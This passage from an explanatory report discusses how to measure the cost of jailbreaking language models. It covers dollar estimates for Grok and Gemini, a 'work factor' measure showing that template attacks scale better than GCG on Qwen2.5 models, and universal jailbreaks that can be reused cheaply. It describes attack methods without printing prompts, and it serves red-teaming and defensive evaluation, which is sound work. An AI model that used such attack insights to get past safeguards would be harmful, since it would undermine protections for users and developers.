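By this method, the median cost across the five types of threat is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. The $14,200 figure comes from the same formula, using a statistical limit on how common a universal jailbreak could be when tests find none. The two stronger models therefore cost at least 87 times as much to break as Grok and 36 times as much as Gemini. FAR.AI's headline gap of more than a hundredfold compares the $14,200 with the simple averages instead of the medians. The models rank in the same order under all the settings that Timm and colleagues tried.

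The $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost of one search method, so an attacker might spend less by getting lucky or using a better method. The cost of a successful search is an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Nobody has proved a lower limit that covers every method.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the effort of an attack in arithmetic operations instead of dollars, because prices depend on hardware and contracts. They borrow the term "work factor" from cryptography, where it means the computation an attacker needs to break a system. They point out that a success rate measured after ten tries doesn't distinguish a model that fails on the first try from one that fails on the tenth.

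Their results also show why testers should look for the attack that needs the least computation. From the smallest to the largest of three Qwen2.5 models, the computation needed to succeed on half the requests rose 20-fold for GCG, but only 2.8-fold for an attack that tries well-known templates. An attacker would choose the templates, so the 20-fold increase offers little practical protection. In another comparison, safety training raised the computation needed for the template attack by just 16% and made GCG more successful.

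Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that defenders should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have, not to achieve perfect robustness. Testers can measure those resources without breaking the image researchers' rule against limiting the attacker's computing, by letting an attack run until it succeeds and recording what it used. If experts can break every model, as Davies found, a test that records only whether they succeed can't distinguish a model that lasts ten minutes from one that lasts seven hours.

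Researchers were also measuring the effort an attack takes before they adopted the perturbation budget for images. In 2005, Lowd and Meek counted the queries needed to get past a spam filter. Apruzzese and colleagues later criticized attack papers for leaving out how much labor and money the attacks required. Such estimates therefore refine the academic rule against testing only with weak or fixed attacks, as long as the attacker may adapt and use the method that takes the least effort or money.

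Whether a high cost of attack provides security depends on who is attacking. Timm and colleagues rate safeguards as strong if breaking them costs more than $5,000, which many criminal groups could afford. An attacker also has to pay only once to find a universal jailbreak, which works on most requests of a given type. Other people can then use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.
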